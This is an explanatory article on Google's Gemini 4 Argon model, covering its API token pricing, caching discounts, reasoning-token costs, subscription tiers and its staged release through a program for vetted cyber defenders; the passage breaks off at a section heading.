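# Gemini 4 Argon: price, paid-only access and release timeline

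## What is Gemini 4 Argon, and how is access to such a model sold?

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model from Google and the first in the Gemini 4 family. It takes text, images, video and sound as input and produces text. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and released it to paying customers on 13 October. Koray Kavukcuoglu's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes it as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". Google says its strength is "deep work", meaning long, multi-step jobs in fields such as programming, finance, law and science.

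According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), Google said that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which measures how well models do finance, coding, legal and tax work. Google also said that its engineers, using Argon, submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools as they go) and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. These last two figures are weak evidence of what an outside customer would get, because they are Google's report on its own staff using its own product.

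Google needed a strong model by then. In February, its Gemini 3.1 Pro had led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a closely watched ranking of models, by four points over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cost less than half as much to run (Dias, 2026, *Nothing is on Fire at Google*). In May, Google promised a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but did not release it that month. By mid-July, the delay was strengthening the view among investors and Google's own researchers that the company was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI at writing software (Hsiao, 2026, *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing*).

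By early September, Google's best entry on the same index, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was in tenth place (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). It was one of the small, fast, cheap models that Google had been releasing every few weeks while the flagship remained unreleased. Later that month, Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro (The News International, 2026, *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both came out within days of Argon's announcement (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

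Developers' use of Google's models had grown by more than a third in a single quarter, Shao reported, and the constraint was computing capacity rather than a lack of customers. But Google lacked a model for the hardest work, and Argon's launch material focused on that work.

### Subscriptions and the API

Someone who wants to type questions into an app buys a subscription. The monthly fee is flat, and the provider limits how much the subscriber can use the model. Google's consumer plans, from least to most expensive, are AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. Fortune (2025) reported prices of $20 a month for AI Pro and $250 for AI Ultra in November 2025. The more expensive plans give wider access. According to *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (Google, 2026), AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers could use the model in the app, but only AI Ultra subscribers could use it in Antigravity, Google's software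 for coding with AI agents.

A company that wants to put the model inside its own product, such as a tool that checks contracts for a law firm, uses the application programming interface (API) instead. The company's software sends a request to the model and receives an answer. Google charges for each request according to its size, so the company pays only for what it uses.

With a subscription, the provider bears the risk of heavy use, which is why subscriptions come with limits. API customers bear that risk themselves, and a badly designed program can run up a large bill overnight. They therefore have to care about the unit of charge, which subscribers mostly don't.

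### What the meter counts

That unit is the token, a piece of text that is often a whole word or part of one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at roughly 60 to 80 English words. Images, audio and video also count as tokens, and one second of audio is 32 tokens.

Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* has a worked example from an older Gemini model. The question "What's the longest word in the English language?" has eight words, and the model's software cuts it into eleven tokens:

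What | ' | s | the | longest | word | in | the | English | language | ?

The apostrophe, the stray "s" and the question mark each count as one. Every token also has a number in the model's vocabulary, and both copies of "the" have the same number, 573. The model works on these numbers rather than on letters. (Argon may well cut the sentence differently, since each model family can have its own way of splitting text.)

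Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including the question, any instructions, attached documents and earlier parts of the conversation. Output tokens are everything the model produces. In another of Google Cloud's samples, the question "Why is the sky blue?" is 6 input tokens and the answer is 311 output tokens. In a second sample on the same page, the answer to the same question is 339 tokens. When budgeting, a developer can count the input tokens before sending them, using a function Google provides, but can't know the exact number of output tokens until the model has finished.

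Every model also has a context window, which limits how many tokens it can take as input and generate as output. Users have to split a contract that doesn't fit. Recent models have high limits. Google Cloud says a Gemini 4 model can generate up to a million tokens in a single output, which is at least 600,000 words by Google's rule of thumb.

Providers may also charge less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. Suppose the law firm's tool asks ten separate questions about one long contract and sends the contract with each question. Without caching, the firm would pay the full rate for the contract all ten times. A provider that offers caching stores the results of its earlier work on the text and charges a reduced rate when the same text is sent again. For Argon, the reduction at launch was 95%.

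For AI agents this discount is a large part of the economics, because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, broke down the tokens and the spending in a set of runs at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. With the model at its low reasoning setting, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives this breakdown:

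| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

Output accounted for more than half of the bill, although it was a very small share of the tokens. Cached input was 90% of the tokens and about a quarter of the bill.

### Why output costs more than input

For every Gemini 4 model on Google Cloud's price list, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The list doesn't include a reason, but the usual engineering explanation is that writing a token occupies the hardware for longer than reading one. The chips can process many tokens of a prompt at the same time because all of the text is already there. To write an answer, the model has to produce one token, add it to the text, and run again to produce the next. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 runs in sequence, and each run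 has to read the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, from memory again. Providers reduce the difference in hardware time, but don't eliminate it, by processing many customers' requests together.

That explains why output costs more than input, but not the exact ratio, which varies among Google's models. Output from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, costs more than eight times as much as input. So the factor of five for Gemini 4 is at least partly a commercial decision.

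### Reasoning tokens and the cost of a task

Many current models, including Argon, work through a problem before they answer it. They write out intermediate steps, check them, and sometimes abandon an approach and start again. The tokens they produce in doing so are reasoning tokens ("thinking tokens" in some of Google's documents). The customer may never read these tokens, but Google bills them as output at the full rate. Google Cloud's price list has a single line for the answer and the reasoning, "response and reasoning". Developers can look up afterwards how many reasoning tokens a request used.

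*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measured how many extra tokens reasoning uses by switching it on and off in Qwen-4B, a small open model. Turning reasoning on raised the model's accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and its average output from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens per question. At the same price per token, that output would cost about four and a half times as much. A large model like Argon won't show the same multiple, but reasoning also increases the number of tokens it uses.

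Whether the extra tokens are worth buying depends on the task. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that reasoning often accounted for most of the money spent. Reasoning was the best value on mathematics and programming, where each step depends on the one before. It was poor value on questions that mainly test recall, as you would expect, since more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

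They also found that returns diminish as the model reasons for longer. Their measure compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't, dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the multiple of tokens used. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from its "high" to its "xhigh" reasoning setting on a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points and the measure fell from 1.147 to 0.683. This implies that the xhigh setting used at least two-thirds more tokens.

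A price per million tokens is therefore a poor guide to what a piece of work will cost. A model that charges half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs 50% more. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting, so their result can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models. That limitation matters little to a buyer who only wants to know which model is cheaper.

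Small models can waste the most tokens. In the tests in *OckBench* (2025), the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while the other, far larger model averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right. The smaller model used most of its tokens on unproductive reasoning.

For this reason, people who compare models increasingly quote the cost per task, which is the average API charge for completing one task in a benchmark. For example, Google charged the same token prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash as for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Shao reported that 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task at high reasoning in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The newer model wrote 30% more output per task and took more steps when it worked as an agent.

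List prices still matter. On DeepSWE, a test in which agents modify existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of the runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash used more output tokens and took more steps, but it cost an average of $2.36 a task, compared with $11.84 for Claude Opus 5, because its tokens were much cheaper. Estimating the cost of a task requires both the list price and the number of tokens the model will use.

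### Two different free tiers

Google offers some of its models for free in two places. One is the Gemini app, where anyone can chat with the models Google makes available without a subscription.

The other is the free tier of the API, which is for developers. In October 2026, shortly before Argon's general release, Google described it as offering free input and output tokens, but only on certain models and with lower usage limits. Google may also use what developers send through the free tier to improve its products, which would rule it out for a law firm with confidential contracts. Google says it doesn't do this with paid traffic. At the time, the free tier included Gemini 3.8 Flash but not the third-generation Pro model, and Google listed access to its "most advanced models" as a benefit of paying.

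The app and the API have separate free tiers, so a model can be in one and missing from the other. Free use of the app doesn't come with free API tokens, nor does the API's free tier include an AI Pro subscription in the app.

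## When was Argon released, and who could use it?

Google released Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity organizations on 30 September 2026. On 13 October, it opened the model to businesses, developers with a paid API account, and AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. Free Gemini users and AI Plus subscribers did not get access.

### The announcement on 30 September

Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced that Argon was "rolling out soon". At the time, the only people outside Google with access were members of its Fairwind Program, according to Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Thousands of Google employees were already using it.

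Google said that developers, companies and consumers would get access later, beginning with paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. It also published the API prices but gave no date for the wider launch, as Kanchwala noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. On 1 October, developers could therefore calculate the cost of a job on Argon without knowing when they could run it.

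The early users also got a different version of the model. For Fairwind members and its own teams, Google removed the "cyber guardrails", which are restrictions meant to stop the model from helping attackers. These restrictions also hinder legitimate security work, because defenders often have to write code that exploits a flaw to prove it is real, and attackers would ask the model for the same thing.

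### The Fairwind Program

Google launched Fairwind on 2 September, four weeks before Argon, in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, a post by Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy. Riley gives the date as 3 September. Its first model was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version of the small 3.8 Flash that Google had trained further for security work. Members use it inside CodeMender, a Google agent that looks for flaws in a company's code, checks that they are real and writes the fixes.

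Flynn's case for the program is about timing. If defenders get a new capability before attackers do, they have what Flynn calls an "adaptation window" in which to find and repair their own weaknesses. Google therefore started with the organizations whose failure would hurt the most people:

- governments and national cybersecurity authorities
- operators of healthcare, telecommunications, energy and financial networks
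- technology platforms on which many other companies' software depends

Flynn counted more than 650 participating partners on launch day, including two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. That figure is best read as an upper limit on how many outside organizations had Argon on 30 September. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described the first recipients as a "select group" reached through Fairwind, which could well mean only some of its members.

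Google runs background checks on applicants to the program, covering their security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Members may use the models only for defense and academic research, which includes authorized simulated attacks and taking malware apart to see how it works. Only a member's own security staff may have access. The organization must track who uses the model, protect logins with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and not share or resell access. Applications go through a Google Cloud account team, so in practice an applicant needs to be a Google Cloud customer.

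These rules suit a bank or a health ministry. An independent security researcher or a small software company with no security team would have trouble meeting them, even with good intentions.

### Google's reasons for the delay

Google gave only safety reasons. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google said it was still strengthening its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and was adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers. Internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested the safeguards. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models.

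The cyber part of this explanation is credible. Google says Argon can find, confirm and patch critical vulnerabilities without human help. It says the model found one that earlier frontier models had missed, in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that the flaw exposed sensitive personal information. As Zorz pointed out, Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw, so outsiders can't check the claim. In another test, the security firm Wiz had models probe live web systems without seeing the source code, and Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google had already restricted Flash Cyber to vetted defenders, so it would have been strange to release a stronger model to the public without preparation.

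Thirteen days is a short head start, though. Flynn says defenders can now produce tested patches in minutes, but a hospital network still has to install them on machines that people are using. If the delay made the public safer, it was probably because Google used the time to finish the guardrails, rather than because defenders fixed everything. Google never put the version without guardrails on general sale.

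Computing capacity may also have influenced the schedule. Shao found in September that Google was short of it, and a staged release spreads out the load. This is a guess, though, as no evidence connects the schedule to a shortage of chips.

### The wait for developers

Developers had been waiting for a new Google flagship since the summer, when Gemini 3.5 Pro failed to appear. Google reported that Argon, its new flagship, scored 77.9% on the software-engineering test DeepSWE, compared with 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But developers outside Fairwind couldn't check that lead by trying Argon on their own code.

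Meanwhile, Google Cloud sold its competitors' models to ordinary customers. Its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the arrival of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. xAI's Grok 4.7 arrived in preview on 30 September, the day Google announced Argon. For almost two weeks, ordinary Google Cloud customers had no access to Argon but could use the model it had beaten on DeepSWE.

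The title of Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (2026) suggests some impatience in the consumer press by the time Argon came out.

### The general release on 13 October

Google opened access at 9 a.m. California time on 13 October. Google listed Argon in its API changelog as generally available that day. Riley (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers*, gives the fullest account of who got it:

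- Developers could build on Argon through the paid tier of the API, at a launch price that Google would double on 1 December.
- AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in conversation.
- Up to 10,000 scientists could apply for six months of free access to the highest usage tier in Antigravity.
- Security teams that wanted Argon without its cyber guardrails still had to apply to Fairwind.

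The consumer release was wider than Google had planned two weeks earlier, when it had limited the first wave to AI Ultra subscribers. Including AI Pro lowered the minimum price of access from about $100 a month to about $20. Some AI Pro subscribers may not have had Argon that day, however. Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro*, described the rollout as just starting, and Google's plans page still listed Argon as rolling out to AI Pro.

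ケータイ Watch's *Google「Gemini 4 Argon」の提供スタート、APIや企業向けに加えAI Ultra/Proユーザーも利用可能に* (2026) gives the release date in Japan as 14 October, because 9 a.m. in California was 1 a.m. the next day in Tokyo. The Japanese launch covered the same consumer plans and the API, along with Gemini for Business, Google's version of Gemini for companies.

Companies that build their own software on Google Cloud could use Argon through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Argon could output up to a million tokens, compared with about 64,000 for earlier Gemini models. At launch, however, programs had to request very long outputs in installments, and on one of Google's interfaces this worked only in the beta version. Google Cloud also added Argon to CodeMender as a preview but kept Gemini 3.8 Flash as the default.

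### What "general release" meant

Kavukcuoglu's 13 October post was titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but users had to pay for access unless they were scientists whose applications Google had accepted. The lack of a free tier also drew criticism.

In Google's changelog, "general availability" means that the company considers a product finished and ready for customers to rely on, as opposed to a preview. Access to a generally available product can still be restricted. On 13 October, for example, the version of Argon without cyber guardrails also became generally available, under the name Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, but only approved Fairwind members could use it.

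Building on a preview rather than a finished product can be expensive for a business. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025, then announced on 26 February 2026 that it would shut the model down on 9 March. Customers had eleven days to test their software on the replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also a preview. A company building on Argon had better grounds to expect some stability.

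Google can retire a model soon after making it generally available. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026. Google retired it eight weeks later, on 8 October, and began automatically sending its traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The release was worldwide in that Google didn't stagger it by country. Riley reported that developers "anywhere" could use the paid API. Consumer access depended on where Google sells its plans. In April 2026, Google listed AI Pro and AI Ultra as available in well over 100 countries and territories, but not in China or Russia. Subscribers had to be at least 13 to use the Gemini app in most countries, and at least 18 in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

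### Access by plan and product

AI Studio is a website where developers try out Google's models and build prototypes. Android Studio is Google's program for writing Android apps, with a built-in AI assistant. The table shows access to the ordinary version of Argon on 13 October and leaves out the offer for scientists. "Probably" and "unclear" mark where the evidence is indirect.

| | Gemini app | AI Mode in Search | Antigravity | AI Studio | Android Studio |
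|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Plus | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Pro | Yes, rolling out | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Ultra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Paid API | No | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Business customers | Yes, in Gemini for Business | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Antigravity is the only tool where Google clearly limited Argon to AI Ultra subscribers at first. AI Pro subscribers began to get it there two days later, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* (Schoon, 2026). This fits Google's June list of Ultra benefits, which included "first access to new models" in Antigravity.

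In the same list, Google promised Ultra subscribers the highest usage limits in AI Studio and Android Studio, but didn't promise them new models before anyone else in those tools.

Argon was on sale through the paid API, so a paying developer could very probably also use it in AI Studio and Android Studio without Ultra. Google's *Choose a tier* lists four ways to use Gemini in Android Studio: a free option, an API key, AI Pro and AI Ultra. An API key works without a subscription. AI Studio is also closely tied to the API, and when Google retires a model from the API, it removes that model from the AI Studio menu. Google's wording for Neon, a Gemini 4 model it released in November, supports this inference. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* quotes Google as offering Neon through the paid API tier "in Google AI Studio and Android Studio".

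It is less clear whether an AI Pro subscription was enough on its own. Since April, AI Pro and AI Ultra had both included higher limits in AI Studio as an alternative to paying for API use, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers now get higher AI Studio limits* (2026). That would normally have given AI Pro subscribers access, but Google kept them out of Antigravity for two days and may have done the same in AI Studio and Android Studio.

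On 13 October, Google added Antigravity's coding interface to the Gemini app for Mac, so users could turn a chat into a coding session without switching apps.

### What the subscriptions cost

By the time Argon appeared, the $250 price that Fortune reported for AI Ultra in November 2025 was out of date. Google cut the top Ultra plan to $200 and added a $100 one at its 2026 I/O developer conference, according to 9to5Google (2026). In June it lowered the price of AI Plus to $4.99 and gave the AI Plus name to a second plan, which costs $9.99 and includes two terabytes of storage. In October, Riley listed AI Pro at $19.99 and AI Ultra from $99.99.

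| Plan | US price per month | Usage quota compared with AI Pro | Argon on 13 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | $4.99 or $9.99 | Lower | No |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 1× | Gemini app and AI Mode |
| AI Ultra, cheaper plan | $99.99 | 5× | Gemini app, AI Mode and Antigravity |
| AI Ultra, top plan | About $200 | 20× | Gemini app, AI Mode and Antigravity |

The quotas for the Ultra plans come from Google's June list of benefits and apply to the Gemini app and Antigravity. The cheaper Ultra plan costs five times as much as AI Pro and has five times the quota, so a subscriber who only wanted to chat with Argon got no more use per dollar by upgrading. The top plan costs ten times as much as AI Pro and has twenty times the quota, which halves the price per unit of use for someone who uses the full quota.

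For a programmer who wanted Argon in Antigravity on the first day, the relevant price was $99.99. Two days of patience saved $80.

### How much Argon a subscriber could use

Google now limits use of the Gemini app by how much computing a subscriber uses, rather than by number of prompts. In April 2026, subscribers could send Gemini 3.1 Pro, its best model at the time, up to 30 prompts a day on AI Plus, 100 on AI Pro and 500 on AI Ultra. Google began replacing these limits on 17 May, for adults only. The new allowance refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly cap. Difficult prompts, long conversations, demanding features and more powerful models use it up faster.

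Under this system, a plan doesn't include a fixed number of Argon prompts. An AI Pro subscriber who asks short questions all week might never notice the limit, but pasting in a long report and asking for a detailed analysis might use up much of a five-hour allowance in one conversation. Riley reported that Ultra had higher Argon limits, which fits Google's multiples of five and twenty, but those multiples are of little help to someone who doesn't know how large the AI Pro allowance is.

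Antigravity has a separate quota. Under the rules Google published in June, AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers who use it up can buy AI credits to keep working. Google deducts the credits at the standard API price of whichever model they are using. Subscribers can choose "Always" to have Antigravity start spending their credits as soon as the quota runs out, or "Never" to get a notice that the quota is gone.

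## What does Argon cost through the API, and how is a bill worked out?

Since 1 December 2026, Argon has cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens through the API. This standard price is twice the launch price, which ended on 30 November. Cached input costs 95% less than fresh input at both prices.

A developer works out a bill by multiplying the number of fresh input, cached input and output tokens by their respective rates and adding the results. Output, which includes the model's reasoning, is often the largest item.

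### The rate card

Google Cloud lists these rates, in dollars per million tokens:

| Service | Price | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Launch | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Ordinary | Standard | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Priority | Launch | $3.60 | $0.18 | $18.00 |
| Priority | Standard | $7.20 | $0.36 | $36.00 |
| Batch or flex | Launch | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
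| Batch or flex | Standard | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |

Text, images, video and sound all cost the same per input token. Sound uses 32 tokens a second, so an hour of recorded speech is about 115,000 tokens and costs 46 cents to send at the standard price.

Priority service costs 1.8 times the ordinary rate and suits software that must respond quickly. Batch and flex cost half the ordinary rate. Batch customers submit a large set of requests and collect the answers later, while flex customers send requests in the usual way but accept slower service. On 16 November, Google Cloud made a "deferred" service generally available, also at half price. Google Cloud says the service works with Argon and is meant to finish each request within 24 hours.

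Batch and flex now cost what ordinary service cost at launch, $2 and $10. A law firm that reviews contracts overnight can keep paying those prices by moving the work to batch.

The table gives the rates for Google's global endpoint, which lets Google process requests in any region. Customers who need a particular region, such as those whose data must stay in the United States, pay 10% more on Google Cloud. At the standard price, they pay $4.40 for input, $0.22 for cached input and $22 for output. Google Cloud lists this output price as $20, but that is almost certainly a misprint. It lists $22 for Carbon, a later Gemini 4 model whose other rates are identical, and *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports $22 for Argon too.

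Google charges extra when Argon uses Google Search. The first 5,000 queries a month are free, and further queries cost $14 per 1,000. The free allowance is shared across all of a customer's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. One request can trigger several queries, and each query counts separately, but Google doesn't charge for the input tokens that the search results add. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) gives the example of a month with 20,000 requests that each trigger two queries. After the free allowance, the remaining 35,000 queries cost $490, not including token charges.

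### How the launch price worked

Google Cloud customers received the launch price as a rebate, "through 50% credits back on net spend", according to a footnote to the price list. Suppose a law firm used 50 million fresh input tokens and 5 million output tokens in November. At $4 and $20 per million tokens, that would come to $300. Google would give back $150 in credits, so the firm's net cost would be the same as at $2 and $10.

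"Net spend" presumably means what a customer owes after other discounts. On that reading, a firm with a negotiated 10% discount would have owed $270 and received $135 in credits. The footnote omits when the credits arrived and what customers could spend them on. The timing matters because a credit that arrives next month doesn't reduce this month's charge.

The rebate didn't cover Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, the version without cyber guardrails. Approved Fairwind members who used it on Google Cloud paid $4 and $20 from its general release on 13 October, while ordinary customers paid half that for the restricted version.

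Developers who used the Gemini API through AI Studio probably got the lower price directly, without credits. Morph checked Google's price page for that API on 25 October and reported plain dated rates for Argon: $2 and $10 through 30 November, then $4 and $20. Google handled its Gemini 3.8 Flash promotion the same way. Its API price list gives $0.75 for input through 31 December and $1.50 afterwards, whereas Google Cloud's list describes the same reduction as credits.

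On 15 October, *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, listed Argon at net prices of $2, $0.10 and $10 on both AI Studio and Google Cloud's global endpoint.

### The caching discount, step by step

Take the law firm that asks ten questions about one contract, and make the contract 80,000 tokens long, or roughly 50,000 to 60,000 words.

On the first request, the firm pays the full input rate for the contract, or 32 cents at the standard price. On the second request, Google's system detects the same contract at the start of the prompt, and those 80,000 tokens cost 1.6 cents. The firm still pays the full input rate for the second question, because it is new text, and the full output rate for the answer, because the discount applies only to input.

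Over ten requests, sending the contract costs 46.4 cents with caching and $3.20 without it. That is a saving of 85.5% rather than 95%, because the first request gets no discount. For *n* requests, the saving on the repeated text is:

95% × (*n* − 1) / *n*

With two requests the firm saves only 47.5%, and with a hundred it saves 94%.

Morph reports that Argon supports only implicit caching, which means Google applies the discount automatically. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces Google's instructions from June, before Argon came out, which describe implicit caching as on by default for Gemini 2.5 and every newer model.

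Some older models also offer explicit caching, in which the developer creates a cache and pays to keep it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour of storage, so storing the 80,000-token contract would cost 36 cents an hour. Google lists no storage fee for Argon, but the developer has less control. Google gives the discount when a request "hits" the cache, so a careful budget allows for some requests that miss.

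Implicit caching can produce a hit only when two requests begin with the same tokens, so the firm should put the contract first and the question last. If its software puts the current time at the top of every request, the requests differ almost from the start and the firm pays full price for the contract each time.

Very short prefixes don't qualify. For Hydrogen and Neon, which Google released after Argon, Google Cloud gives a minimum of 4,096 tokens. Argon's minimum may well be the same.

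Changing the instructions at the top of a long conversation normally breaks the cache match too. On 3 December, Google introduced a way to update them without losing the cache, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It works with Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, but not Argon.

The 95% discount continued after the promotional period, since the standard rate of $0.20 is still 5% of $4, although Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026) described it as an offer for that period. Google also doesn't charge for putting Argon's input into the cache, but from 12 January 2027 it will charge 1.25 times the input rate to do this on Hydrogen and Neon.

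### One request, worked through

Now suppose the firm sends 100,000 input tokens. The 80,000-token contract is already in the cache, and the other 20,000 tokens are a new draft of some clauses with a request to compare them. Argon produces 20,000 output tokens, including its reasoning.

| | Tokens | Cost at launch price | Cost at standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 20,000 | $0.040 | $0.080 |
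| Cached input | 80,000 | $0.008 | $0.016 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.200 | $0.400 |
| Total | 120,000 | $0.248 | $0.496 |

Without caching, all 100,000 input tokens would have been charged at the full rate, and the total would have been $0.40 at the launch price or $0.80 at the standard price. Caching therefore saves 38%. Each cached token is discounted by 95%, but caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, which makes up most of the bill.

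If the finished comparison is 4,000 tokens and the other 16,000 output tokens are reasoning, the reasoning costs 32 cents at the standard price, almost two-thirds of the total.

In this case, the choice of service changes the bill more than caching does. At the standard price, the same request costs 49.6 cents on the ordinary service, 24.8 cents on batch or flex, and 89.3 cents on priority. A non-global endpoint raises the ordinary cost to 54.6 cents.

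### What happens when the output changes

The next table shows costs at the standard price for the same 100,000 input tokens, 80,000 of them cached, and varying amounts of output. At the launch price, the costs were half as much and the percentages were the same.

| Output tokens | Cost with caching | Cost without caching | Saved by caching | Output's share of the cached bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
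| 1,000 | $0.116 | $0.420 | 72% | 17% |
| 5,000 | $0.196 | $0.500 | 61% | 51% |
| 20,000 | $0.496 | $0.800 | 38% | 81% |
| 50,000 | $1.096 | $1.400 | 22% | 91% |
| 100,000 | $2.096 | $2.400 | 13% | 95% |

Caching saves 30.4 cents in every row. That is most of the bill when Argon picks one date out of the contract, but a very small part of it when Argon writes a long report. Input and output cost the same amount when the output is 4,800 tokens long. Beyond that point, the firm can save more by shortening the output than by trimming the prompt.

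Developers can control what a request costs by choosing one of Argon's three thinking levels (low, medium and high), which control how much it reasons, and by setting a maximum number of output tokens. A low maximum can cut off the answer after the developer has already paid for the reasoning. To limit the bill from a runaway program, Google introduced spending caps for individual projects in AI Studio in March.

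### Why agents benefit more from caching

Caching saves more on an agent's bill because so much of the input is repeated history. For example, an agent might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and work through 30 steps. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens and its tools return 2,000, so the history grows by 3,000 tokens a step. At the last step, the agent sends 107,000 tokens.

Added together, the 30 requests contain 1,905,000 input tokens. Only 107,000 of them are new, and the other 1,798,000 are repeats. If every repeat hits the cache, the bill at the standard price is:

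- fresh input: 107,000 tokens, $0.43
- cached input: 1,798,000 tokens, $0.36
- output: 30,000 tokens, $0.60

The total is $1.39. Without caching, the same job would cost $8.22, so caching saves 83%. Cached input is about 93% of the tokens in this example, close to the 90% that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found in real coding runs.

A cache miss late in the job is expensive. If the cache fails only on the last step, Google bills 107,000 tokens at the full rate instead of 3,000, which adds about 40 cents to a job that should have cost $1.39. It is worth checking how many input tokens Google bills as cached.

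### The million-token limit

Argon has a single limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output together, according to Google Cloud. A customer who sends 900,000 tokens of documents has about 148,000 left for output. For Hydrogen and Neon, which have the same limit, Google counts the model's reasoning and any instructions it sends to tools as output, along with the final answer. Argon very probably works the same way, so the model could run out of room before it finishes answering a hard question about a huge set of documents.

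The limit also caps the cost of one completion, which is everything the model writes in response to a request. A prompt that fills the limit costs about $4.19 at the standard price. A tiny prompt whose output fills the limit costs about $21, or about $38 with priority service.

On Hydrogen and Neon, each installment of a very long output can contain up to 65,536 tokens, so a full-length output would take sixteen.

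### When a long completion fails

Google Cloud normally charges only for requests that succeed (response code 200), so the customer pays for neither input nor output if a request returns an error.

Since 13 November 2026, Google has made an exception for long completions. When a completion from a Gemini 4 model exceeds 32,000 tokens, Google charges for "retrievable token usage" even if the request later fails because either the customer's software or Google's server stopped waiting (a timeout). The exception doesn't cover other kinds of failure.

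Such timeouts are a realistic risk because long outputs are slow to generate. In mid-October, ModelIndex measured Argon at 105 tokens a second on Google Cloud's global endpoint. At that speed, writing 32,000 tokens takes about five minutes, and writing a million takes more than two and a half hours. Many programs cancel a request well before then unless a developer has changed their settings.

Automatic retries make the problem worse. The output for a 200,000-token report costs $4 at the standard price. If two attempts time out near the end and the third succeeds, the firm could pay almost $12. Under the earlier rule, it would have paid only for the successful attempt.

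Google's price list doesn't define "retrievable", but it most naturally means text that the customer can still collect after the failure. If so, the money isn't wasted as long as the customer's software fetches the partial output and continues from there. If the software starts again from the beginning, the customer pays twice for the same work.

Google probably changed the rule because of the cost of computing. Under the old rule, a customer's program could use Google's chips for an hour, disconnect and owe nothing. That mattered less when Gemini models stopped at about 64,000 tokens.

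### When was Argon cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro?

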